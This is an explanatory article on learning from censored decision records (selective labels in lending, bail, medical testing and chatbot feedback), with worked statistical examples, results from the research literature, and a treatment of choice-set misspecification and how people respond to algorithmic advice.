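# Learning from censored records of human decisions and approval signals

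## What a decision record contains and what it leaves out

A decision record is a log of cases that shows what somebody decided about each one and, for some of them, what happened afterwards. Banks keep these records for loan applications, courts for bail hearings, and hospitals for patients and tests. Companies that run AI assistants log conversations, along with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that some users give an answer. Engineers like to train models on these records because they are large and already exist. A bank, for example, might use ten years of application records to train a model that predicts who will repay.

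A lender's file shows repayment only for people who got a loan. Those people are not a random sample of applicants, because somebody chose them, usually by guessing whether they would repay, which is also what engineers now want to predict. Researchers call such a record *censored*, in a broad sense, because it systematically omits part of what happened or could have happened.

### One loan file

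Suppose the owner of a bakery asks a bank for $20,000 over five years. The loan officer could lend the whole sum, lend $12,000, ask for a guarantor, charge a higher rate or refuse. These options make up the *choice set*, and the file rarely lists them. The reporting instructions for US mortgage lenders on omb.report give eight codes for the action taken on an application, including codes for a loan made, a denial, a withdrawal and an approval that the applicant did not accept. No code covers a smaller loan that the officer considered but did not offer. If the baker's file records only a denial, a later reader cannot tell whether the bank would have refused any loan or only one of $20,000.

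The file shows what the loan officer decided, but seldom why. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses the word "intangibles" for what people take into account but never write down, such as a vague answer about a gap in the bakery's accounts. The final choice is also not always the lender's, since some approved applicants turn down the loan.

A bank can observe whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan. D'Amour encountered this problem while consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers' decisions. The repayment data showed who was right when the model predicted default on a loan that an officer had approved, but not when the model would have approved someone whom an officer had refused. A bank can therefore use its own files to check whether it should tighten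 its lending, but they are little help in deciding whether to loosen it.

Even when there is an outcome, it is missing from the record unless somebody reports it. The bank may sell the loan in its third year, after which it no longer receives the payments. A borrower who stays current by borrowing from her brother looks the same on paper as one who never struggled. The mortgage codes have no entry for repayment, so a researcher who has only those codes can see decisions but not outcomes.

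### Bail, medical tests and chatbots

Information drops out of other decision records at the same four points, though not in the same amounts.

| | Bail decision | Test for heart disease | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options on the table | Release, release with conditions, money bail of some amount, detention | Discharge, stress test, catheterisation | Every answer the system could have produced |
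| Option taken | The judge's order, and then whether the defendant finds the money | The doctor's order, without what the doctor noticed at the bedside | The answer that appeared on the screen |
| Visible outcome | Court attendance and new crime, for released defendants | A firm diagnosis, for tested patients | Whether the advice worked, often long after the chat ended |
| Report of the outcome | Arrests, which are not the same as offences | Whatever reaches the hospital's files | A click, from the users who bother |

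In the bail case, both the judge and the defendant affect who is released. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how the judge decides whether to set bail and at what amount, and the defendant then pays or fails to pay. A defendant who cannot raise the money may stay in jail, where they cannot miss a court date and have little chance to commit a new crime. The record for released defendants is also flawed because it contains re-arrests, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, depend on where the police patrol and what people report as well as on who offends.

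A patient has a disease or doesn't, whether or not a doctor tests for it, but a loan can be repaid only if it is granted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this distinction between labels that exist for everyone but are hidden for some, and labels that exist only after acceptance. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies a medical example, models that read electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors get a firm diagnosis only by passing a catheter to the heart, which they do for only some patients. Later events can also provide evidence of a hidden disease. Schubert and colleagues checked whether untested patients died or had a major cardiac event within 30 days, but they warn that this is a rough proxy, since some missed cases lead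 to no such event and some events have other causes. A refused loan has no hidden outcome to look for, so one can only ask whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Chatbot logs lose the most information about the consequences of an answer after the user reads it. The log contains a reaction only if the user leaves one, and most do not. Users who do react may not know whether the answer was right. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to an answer that states the wrong tax deadline, then be fined two months later for missing the real one.

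### Potential outcomes, selection and overlap

Let X be the features on file (income, credit history, years in business) and let D be the decision, with D = 1 for a loan and D = 0 for a refusal. A *potential outcome*, Y(d), is what would happen to the applicant under decision d, whether or not anyone makes that decision. So Y(1) is 1 if the baker would default on a loan and 0 if she would repay it, even if the bank refuses her. The record shows only Y(D), the outcome under the decision the officer made. Liu and colleagues give this limit its standard name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". In lending, the outcome under refusal is a known constant, as D'Amour notes, so only Y(1) is of interest.

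The notation assumes that the baker's outcome depends on the decision itself and not on who or what made it, so a loan from an officer and the same loan from an algorithm lead to the same outcome. It also assumes that the baker's outcome does not depend on the bank's decisions about other people. This second assumption is easily violated, because a loan to a rival bakery across the street may well change whether the baker's business survives.

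The *selection indicator*, Z, is 1 if the record shows the outcome and 0 if it does not. In a simple loan file Z equals D, but they differ when an applicant declines an approved loan or the bank sells a borrower's loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true one. If default is coded as 1, a 0 in the outcome column can mean either a repaid loan or no loan, so a model trained on that column without regard to Z will learn to predict that refused applicants are safe.

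The *propensity* is the probability of selection for a case with given features, P(Z = 1 | X = x). *Overlap* means that this probability is above zero for every kind of case. Many methods need strict overlap, in which the probability stays above some fixed positive number, because observing one case in a million from a group is little better than observing none. Real decision rules often break the condition. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants may be ineligible for release before trial if the charge is murder or the violation of a domestic violence protective order. If no judge ever releases such defendants, even a very long record contains no data on how they behave on release, and a model can only extrapolate from other people.

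### Three kinds of missing outcome

How much harm the gaps do depends on why they are there. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if selection does not depend on the case, so that P(Z = 1 | X, Y\*) = P(Z = 1). A bank that approved this month's applications by lottery would produce such a record, because its borrowers would be a random sample of its applicants.

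Outcomes are *missing at random* if, among cases with the same recorded features, selection does not depend on the outcome: P(Z = 1 | X, Y\*) = P(Z = 1 | X). Suppose the bank approves 80% of applicants with steady incomes and 30% of the others, choosing by lot within each group. Its borrowers differ from its applicants, but only in ways explained by the recorded features. The name is misleading because selection need not be haphazard. In causal inference, the corresponding condition on decisions is called *unconfoundedness*.

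Outcomes are *missing not at random* if selection still depends on the outcome after accounting for the recorded features. Suppose two bakers submit identical loan applications. One hesitates when the officer asks about a former business partner, so the officer refuses her, but the file doesn't record why. If people who hesitate at that question default more often, then among applicants with identical forms, the bank is more likely to approve those who would repay.

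Missing at random and overlap are separate conditions. For example, a bank that approves everyone above a score of 600 and nobody below it uses only recorded features, so its outcomes are missing at random, but it has no overlap below 600. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* needs both conditions to produce a single estimate. When the decision maker sees information that isn't in the record, the paper provides only a range, and only for a specific way of counting errors.

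A bank can test whether its outcomes are missing completely at random by comparing the recorded features of approved and refused applicants. If the features differ, approval was not random. The bank cannot tell from the record alone whether the outcomes are missing at random or not at random, because that would require the refused applicants' outcomes. The answer also depends on which features the model uses. A doctor who orders a catheterisation has heard the patient describe the pain and read the blood results. If the hospital recorded all of that, the outcomes may be missing at random for a model that uses the whole chart but not for one that uses only the electrocardiogram.

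### Censoring, truncation and selective labels

In statistics, "censored" has a narrower meaning than it does here. A value is censored if it is known only to lie beyond some limit. The encyclopedia entry *Sample Selection Bias* gives the example of a survey in which some people's incomes are known only to be $15,000 or more. Loan files have such values too. If the baker's loan is eighteen months old and in good order, the time until she defaults is so far known only to be more than eighteen months.

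In *truncation*, the whole case is missing. If a clerk tells the baker that she has no chance and she never fills in the form, the bank has no file on her. *Selective labels* lie in between. The file contains all the features and the decision, but the outcome is blank because of that decision. An analyst can still estimate the propensity by comparing approved and refused applicants. With truncation there are no refused cases to compare, so the estimate has to come from another source.

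Several fields ran into this problem separately. In medicine it is called *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors had little information on cancer among men with low PSA, because they traditionally sent men for a prostate biopsy only if this blood test came out above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. Begg and Greenes published a method of correcting for the bias in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that they reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. In economics the standard reference is *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), in which Heckman treated selection as a variable missing from the regression and applied the idea to women's labour supply, where wages are visible only for women who have jobs. Lenders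 developed *reject inference*, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid and adds the estimates to the training data. Machine learning researchers took up the problem later, and the name "selective labels" dates from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used bail as their leading example.

### Predicting the decision or predicting the outcome

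An engineer can use the same record of loan decisions to train one model that predicts what the loan officer would decide and another that predicts what the borrower would do. De-Arteaga and colleagues built both kinds of model from the files of a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide whether each call warrants an investigation. The data covered 83,311 referrals between 2010 and 2014, with over 800 variables for each. Every referral had a decision, but only the investigated ones had an outcome, which was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days.

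The model of the decision has no selective labels problem, because no decisions are missing, and the researchers could test it in the usual way on held-out cases. But a perfect model of the call workers would repeat all their mistakes, as well as pick up some of what they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that workers weigh a broader set of harms than placement outside the home, so their decisions carry information about dangers that the file doesn't record.

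The outcome model predicts something closer to what the county wants to know, but it learns only from investigated calls. The researchers compared the two models on calls that workers would almost certainly have screened out. If the outcome model rates such calls as high risk, one of the two models is wrong. In the real data, the outcome model gave them fairly low risks. This is reassuring, but it doesn't test the model, because nobody saw what happened to those children.

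"The outcome" is also incompletely defined unless we specify the decision it followed. Liu and colleagues warn against models that pool all past cases without accounting for the decision made in each. If a defendant came to court after months of supervision, we learn little about how the same person would have behaved without it. A model that mixes supervised and unsupervised defendants will become inaccurate when the supervision programme grows or closes. Chatbot feedback also needs careful interpretation, because a model trained on thumbs-up clicks predicts whether a user will click, not whether the answer was correct.

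De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an outcome model trained on past decisions estimates a different probability from the one the decision-maker needs. The bank needs P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with features X would default. A model trained on its past loans estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of default for an applicant with those features whom an officer had already approved.

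## Why a model trained on the selected cases is wrong about the rest

The gap between those two probabilities comes from information the loan officer used but never wrote down. An example with round numbers shows roughly how large the gap can be.

### A thousand identical applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the same loan, and their forms all show the same income, credit history and years in business. Half run sound businesses and would default 10% of the time, while the other half are in trouble and would default 50% of the time. The loan officer meets each applicant and partly senses the difference, so she approves 80% of the sound applicants and 20% of the troubled ones.

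| | Sound | Troubled | Total | Defaults if given a loan | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 | 500 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 18% |
| Refused | 100 | 400 | 500 | 10 + 200 = 210 | 42% |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The bank has outcomes only for the first row. Because the forms are all alike, a model has to give every applicant the same prediction, and 18% fits the bank's data best. If the bank then drops the officer and lends to everyone with this form, it will expect 180 defaults and get 300. If it uses the model to choose borrowers from the people she refused, 42% of those it chooses will default.

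The officer did nothing wrong, and the model would be less accurate if she were better at screening applicants. If she approved 95% of the sound applicants and 5% of the troubled ones, the model would learn a default rate of 12%. If she approved applicants at random, it would learn the correct rate of 30%.

A longer record doesn't help either, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the same wrong estimate. With 500 approved loans, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 21%. With 500,000, it runs from 17.9% to 18.1%.

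### Where the error comes from

As before, Y = 1 means that an applicant would default on a loan. The default rate for all applicants with features x is an average of the rates among the approved and the refused, weighted by how many there are of each. Rearranging that average gives

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | x) × δ(x),

where δ(x) is the default rate among refused applicants minus the rate among approved ones. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, call δ the "confounding function". In the example it is 42 − 18 = 24 percentage points, and the bank refuses half the applicants, so the true rate is 18 + 0.5 × 24 = 30%. The bank can calculate everything on the right-hand side except δ.

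To see why δ is not zero, let U be the hidden factor, here whether the business is sound. Among applicants with features x, let m(U) be the chance of default and s(U) the chance of approval, and suppose that U is the only hidden thing that links the two. Each type of applicant appears among the approved in proportion to its approval rate, so the default rate there is E[m(U)s(U)] / E[s(U)]. Subtracting the true rate, E[m(U)], leaves

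error = Cov(m(U), s(U)) / E[s(U)].

Sound applicants have a default rate 20 points below average and an approval rate 30 points above average, while troubled applicants have a default rate 20 points above average and an approval rate 30 points below. The covariance between approval and default is −0.06. Dividing it by the overall approval rate of 0.5 gives −0.12, which is the difference between the 18% default rate among approved applicants and the 30% rate among all applicants.

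The error is zero if the hidden factor affects only approval or only default, but not if it takes two values and affects both. The effects of several hidden factors could cancel out, but a bank couldn't know whether they had. The sign of the error depends on what the decision maker is looking for. Lenders select people who seem likely to repay, so their records make everyone else look too safe. Doctors select people who seem ill, so a model trained on test results tends to overestimate disease among untested patients with similar charts.

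### When the error disappears

Now suppose the officer records her impression of each business on the form. Of the 400 approved applicants marked as sound, 40 default, and of the 100 marked as troubled, 50 default. A model that uses the mark will predict default rates of 10% and 50%. These rates are also right for the applicants she refused because, although she still favours sound businesses, her selection now depends only on recorded features.

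The model also has to be flexible enough to use those features properly. Suppose default risk falls steeply as income rises to $40,000 and is flat after that, and the bank lends mostly to people above that level. A straight line fitted to its loans will be nearly flat and badly underestimate the risk for poorer applicants.

Overlap is the remaining condition. If the officer refuses every applicant she marks as troubled, the mark has the same value on every loan in the training data, so the model can't learn that it matters and will probably predict 10% for troubled applicants too. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels often break overlap in this way, because people make the same decision every time about the cases they find easiest. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a deployed model accepts only people with one value of its single feature,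 and they all have the same outcome, so retraining on the accepted cases teaches it nothing about anyone else. Ulichney and Coston note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) that a bank can at least partly check for overlap by looking for kinds of applicant that it never approves.

Recording more about each applicant helps if it captures what the officer noticed, but it can do harm when the recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the one of interest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences for the same number of arrests, but is more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little to do with offending, adding it to a model improves predictions of arrest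 but worsens predictions of crime.

### Why the usual test misses it

Engineers normally hold back part of their data, train a model on the rest and test it on the part they held back. In the lending example, the held-back cases are also approved loans. About 18% of them default, so a prediction of 18% looks correct.

Testing only on approved loans would even lead the bank to choose the wrong model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On approved loans, a model that predicts 18% scores 0.148, and one that predicts 30%, the true rate among all applicants, scores 0.162. On all 1,000 applicants, the first model scores 0.224 and the second 0.210. The bank could discover this only by lending to some people it would normally refuse.

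De-Arteaga and colleagues produced the same blind spot with data from the child maltreatment hotline. They altered the records so that workers investigated only calls that a model of their past decisions gave more than a 90% chance of being investigated, and they made all the other calls harmless. The outcome model, trained on the investigated calls, did not generalize to the harmless ones. Testing it on investigated calls did not reveal this failure, which appeared only when the researchers added calls that workers would almost certainly have screened out to the test set.

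Evaluation can also fail when the model is correct. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and gave their model the exact formula that generated the outcomes. Its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it catches, was 0.75 among all patients. Measured sensitivity fell to 0.63 when the visible cases were mostly borderline and rose to 0.85 when they were mostly clear-cut. Selection depended only on recorded features in both simulations, so the outcomes were missing at random. A flexible model can learn from such data without bias, but its average test score will still reflect the wrong mix of patients.

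Corbin and colleagues also tried selection that depended on the outcome itself. Measured sensitivity stayed at 0.75, because the visible positive cases were still a random sample of all positive cases, but measured calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, was wrong. In one version, the record included every positive case and half of the negative ones. If the model correctly gives a group of patients a 50% risk, two thirds of the visible patients in that group will be positive, so the model will seem to underestimate risk.

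Using Stanford patient records, Corbin and colleagues simulated software that advises doctors to skip a laboratory test when its result is predictable. If doctors take the advice, the tests they still order are the ones whose results are hard to predict. The researchers measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the tests that doctors still ordered, AUROC was up to 20% below its true value. A hospital that relied on this lower figure could abandon a useful tool.

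Selection also biases comparisons between models. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates two equally good models for choosing embryos, each with an AUROC of 0.76. If the clinic used the first model to choose which embryos to transfer, its AUROC on those embryos is only 0.59. The second model's is 0.74 if the two models' ratings have a correlation of 0.25, and 0.66 if the correlation is 0.75. The first model scores lower because the embryos it rated worst have already been removed, and its ratings distinguish less well among the rest. A bank that compared a new credit model with a loan officer on loans she had approved would give the new model the same unfair advantage.

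Moving a model to another hospital adds a second difference between the test cases and the patients it will be used on. Ulichney and Coston trained models on one hospital's intensive care patients and estimated the models' error at three others, for outcomes such as a raised heart hormone that are known only if a clinician orders the test. For some outcomes and hospitals, the error on tested patients at the original hospital was well below their corrected estimate for the new hospital. The true error is unknown because untested patients have no results. In simulated data, where the true error was known, every method they tried, including their own, became more biased as a hidden factor more strongly influenced both testing and outcomes.

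*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose neurological recovery nobody observed. It scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcomes are certain, and compares its predictions for the others with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Those guesses may be wrong, but they cover the patients whom the standard test omits.

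### Unequal errors across groups

Suppose the 1,000 applicants all belong to group A, and another 1,000 with identical forms and the same mix of businesses belong to group B. The officer knows group A well and sorts its applicants as before. She finds group B hard to judge, so she approves half of its applicants more or less at random. Among approved borrowers, 18% default in group A and 30% in group B. A model that can see the group, or a postcode that reveals it, will rate group B much riskier, although the groups are equally risky and she approved 500 people from each.

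This effect depends on how well the officer tells sound applicants from troubled ones within each group. Unequal approval rates alone don't cause it. If she approved 40% of group B's sound applicants and 10% of its troubled ones, exactly half her rates for group A, group B's approved borrowers would also default 18% of the time, and the model would be equally wrong about both groups.

Counting untested patients as healthy in medical records can cause a cruder error. If 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors test 80% of the sick patients in one group and only 40% in the other, the recorded rates will be 8% and 4%. A model trained on these records will learn that the second group is half as likely to be ill. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns about such labels and recommends asking who got tested or referred before treating a diagnosis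 as the truth.

The same selection undermines checks for unfairness. A lender can compare approval rates between groups without knowing any outcomes. But if it compares error rates using only accepted applicants, which *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* calls a naive approach, it ignores everyone it refused. Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden selection, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong hidden selection would have to be for the difference to disappear, so the bank's conclusion depends on whether it finds that level plausible. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises practitioners to check that a measured gap is real before they try to fix it.

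### Heart attacks that an electrocardiogram can't show

So far the hidden factor has made predictions too high or too low. Schubert and colleagues show that it can also reverse a model's ranking, so that the patients it rates as safest are the most at risk. They studied acute coronary syndrome, the sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), while others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG.

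Doctors have an obvious reason to send a patient with an alarming ECG for catheterisation. A patient with a normal ECG usually goes only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, those with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have disease that an ECG can't show. A model trained only on these patients' ECGs and catheterisation results can learn that a normal ECG is a danger sign.

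In the version of the simulation with the most selective testing, 70% of disease is invisible on the ECG. Among patients with the cleanest traces, doctors test about 82% of those with invisible disease and 14% of those without it. Among patients with the most abnormal traces, they test 90% of both groups. A model that estimates risk perfectly among tested patients will give the cleanest trace a 75% chance of disease and the most abnormal trace a 56% chance. Among untested patients, the true figures are 14% and 56%. The model's AUROC for untested patients is 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

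Schubert and colleagues then looked for this reversal in records from a hospital emergency department. They trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The department had 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 with neither catheterisation nor a stress test. For the untested patients, they used a major cardiac event within 30 days as a rough proxy. They also trained models for particular forms of the disease on 13,589 catheterised patients in Chongqing and applied them to the same emergency patients.

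| What the model learned to predict | AUROC for stent or bypass, catheterised patients | AUROC for major cardiac event, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.680 |
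| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

The three models trained at the hospital did well on catheterised patients and worse than chance on untested ones. The two columns show different outcomes, which could account for some of the drop. But the models of specific heart attacks predicted cardiac events in the same untested patients fairly well, so the ECGs contained useful information about those patients. Among untested patients, the rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest blocked-artery scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. With the unstable angina model's scores, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

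The unstable angina result may also have a simpler explanation. That model's negative examples included patients with heart attacks, so training encouraged it to give low scores to traces that looked like one. It also ranked catheterised patients the wrong way round for cardiac events, with an AUROC of 0.402, so applying the model to untested patients can't be the whole cause. The three models trained on stents and bypasses are better evidence for the mechanism.

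Schubert and colleagues used the simulation to check whether they could correct the problem by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. The AUROC stayed at 0.378 when they judged resemblance from the ECG alone, but rose to 0.638 when they also used the hidden clinical signs that had prompted doctors to test.

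## Unrecorded options and ignored advice

A model that predicts decisions avoids the selective labels problem, but engineers often also want to learn what a person preferred or thought best. For that they need to know what else the person could have chosen and whether anyone had advised the person, and most records contain neither.

### Tea, coffee and the choice set

The standard model of choice gives every option a value and assumes that people usually, but not always, pick an option with a higher value. If v(c) is the value of option c, and C is the choice set, the probability of picking c is

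P(c | C) = exp(v(c)) / Σ exp(v(k)),

where the sum runs over every option k in C. With two options, the difference in value is the logarithm of the odds. Economists call this the logit model. Robotics researchers call a person who behaves this way *Boltzmann-rational*, and they multiply the values by a number, β, for how reliably the person picks the better option. Here β is 1.

Suppose an office worker drinks tea on 80 of 100 days and coffee on the other 20. If the kitchen always had both, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of tea, so tea is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than coffee.

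Now suppose that the coffee machine was broken on 75 of those days. She drank tea on all 75 because there was nothing else, so those days are not evidence of her taste. On the 25 days when she had a choice, she drank tea 5 times and coffee 20 times. The odds were 4 to 1 in favour of coffee, so coffee is worth ln 4 more than tea. The log of drinks is the same in both cases, but the first analysis predicts that she will have coffee on 20% of days once the machine works, and the second predicts 80%.

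If tea was always available and coffee was available on N days, the estimated advantage of coffee is ln(20 / (N − 20)). This is −1.39 when N is 100 and zero when N is 40, and it grows without limit as N approaches 20. An analyst who doesn't know N can therefore put a lower limit on this advantage but no upper limit, even with another thousand days of the same log.

People can also overlook options that are open to them. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) studies how households choose their car insurance deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. The choices are consistent with households that are only slightly averse to risk but consider only some of the deductibles on offer. The choices of more than three in four households can't be explained without assuming that they considered a limited set.

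Economists have two main ways to estimate preferences when they can't see the choice set. *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2021) calls them "integrating over" and "differencing out". The first averages over the choice sets the person might have had, so it needs a model of how likely each one was. The second uses only options that were certainly available. If the office worker drank both tea and coffee last week and the kitchen hasn't changed since, she could have had either today, and the analyst can compare those two while ignoring whatever else was in the cupboard. The logit model permits this because the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Both methods need information or assumptions from outside the log. Guevara, in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice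 set heterogeneity"*, argues that the survey is imprecise on an important point about when such estimates become accurate as the data grow.

### Robots that assume the wrong options

Robotics researchers have the same problem when they try to infer a person's preferences from a demonstration. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

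If someone picks an option that the robot assumed was unavailable, the robot can at least detect the mistake. Freedman and colleagues studied the errors that a robot can't detect this way. They classified these errors by whether the robot assumes too many options or too few, and by whether the best option was actually available to the person.

They tested each class in four simulated 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a randomly chosen set. The robot used the demonstration to estimate how much the person cared about lava and route length, then planned its own route. *Regret* is how much worse this route was, by the person's true values, than the route of a robot that knew the real choice set. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

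| Class | Options the robot assumes | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret, 24 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't make the robot's route worse. The mean for B3 is high because of a few very bad trials. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half the net total for the class. In a B3 error, the demonstration can be the worst route the robot thinks was possible. For example, a person whose only two routes are both bad takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly believes that shorter routes with less lava were open, so it infers that the person prefers long routes through lava.

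Swapping the real and assumed choice sets turns an error in A1 into one in A2, or the reverse, and flips the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages zero if both versions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set. However, the robot tends to be too sure of what it has learned when it assumes too few options, and too unsure when it assumes too many.

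Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. The evidence is weak, because the small benefit in A2 is indistinguishable from zero, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 trials. The researchers also acknowledge that randomly chosen sets are unrealistic.

Assuming a large choice set is also the mistake in the tea example. Coffee, the worker's favourite drink, was unavailable on 75 days, and an analyst who assumes she could have had it on those days makes a B2 error. Freedman and colleagues note that B2 avoids the worst kind of inference only if the person had more than one option, and she had only one. Their only experiment with a realistic human bias has the same structure. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered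 a better route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Regret was 0.666. A designer should therefore assume a large choice set only if the person probably considered their best option.

Errors in the formula for choice matter less than errors in the choice set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes theoretical work by Skalse and Abate, who found that the Boltzmann model tolerates quite a range of errors about how people choose, while a model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates none. But the two analyses of the tea drinker reach opposite conclusions even though both use the right formula.

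### Following advice and agreeing with it

Suppose hospital software recommends a drug for some patients, and the hospital logs only what the doctor prescribed. Of 100 patients, 70 received the drug. Without the advice, the doctors might have prescribed it to the same 70, or to only 20. If the hospital switched the software off, prescriptions would stay at 70 in the first case and fall to 20 in the second. The log also doesn't show whether the doctors of the other 30 patients rejected the advice or never received any.

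If the hospital also logs the advice, it can tell rejected advice from no advice, but it still can't tell whether a doctor who followed the advice already agreed with it. To know that, the hospital would have to record the doctor's opinion before giving the advice.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) uses data from an earlier experiment on bail. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant would break the terms of release, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The experiment recorded their first estimates as well as their final ones, which made it possible to measure how accurate they were without advice and whether the advice helped. In 66% of cases, their first estimate was already at least as accurate as the algorithm's. It was strictly more accurate in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those, participants did worse after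 seeing the algorithm's estimate.

People may also follow advice that they think is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision maker who suffers an extra loss for a mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation. A judge, for instance, might fear the headlines if she releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining. Suppose she assigns a loss of 1 to detaining a harmless defendant and 4 to releasing a dangerous one. She should then release anyone whose risk is at most 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If ignoring a recommendation to detain adds 5 to the loss from a wrong release, her limit falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. She will now detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 15% after considering the recommendation. The log will show that she followed the advice, and an engineer who reads this as agreement will conclude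 that the algorithm is better than the judge thinks it is.

### Why past decisions can't show how people will respond

A company about to introduce a hiring algorithm usually has years of hiring decisions that managers made without one. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) shows why the company can't use those decisions to predict how managers will react to the algorithm.

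They treat a manager's decision in the same way as a potential outcome. For each applicant, there is a decision that the manager would make after a recommendation to hire, one after a recommendation not to hire, and one with no recommendation. That gives eight possible patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess exclude the four in which a recommendation would push the manager the wrong way, which leaves these:

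| Manager's attitude to the applicant | Advised not to hire | No advice | Advised to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly against | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Against, but will follow advice | Reject | Reject | Hire |
| In favour, but will follow advice | Reject | Hire | Hire |
| Firmly in favour | Hire | Hire | Hire |

The company's old files contain only the "no advice" column. An applicant whom a manager rejected could belong in either of the first two rows. The algorithm can't change any of these rejections if all the applicants belong in the first row, but it can reverse every one if they all belong in the second. The company can't find out which row they belong in by collecting more old files. After it introduces the algorithm, it still sees only one column for each applicant. An applicant hired after the algorithm recommended them could belong in any of the last three rows.

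McLaughlin and Spiess showed how much this matters in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each made 25 decisions. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithms had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. The *Predictive* algorithm recommended whatever was most often right for each personality type. The *Complementary* algorithm left out the engineers, whom participants could already judge, and recommended what was best for the rest.

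The two algorithms gave different advice on only one of the five personality types, and Complementary would have led to more mistakes than Predictive if everyone had followed its advice. But participants tended to overrule the algorithm on engineers. They made the right decision 69.5% of the time with no advice, 76.2% with Predictive and 81.6% with Complementary.

The researchers then tried to design an algorithm using only the decisions of participants who had no advice. The result depended on an assumption about how much more willing people are to follow advice when they would otherwise make a mistake. One assumed value produced Predictive again, and a higher one produced Complementary. The researchers couldn't tell from the unassisted decisions which was better.

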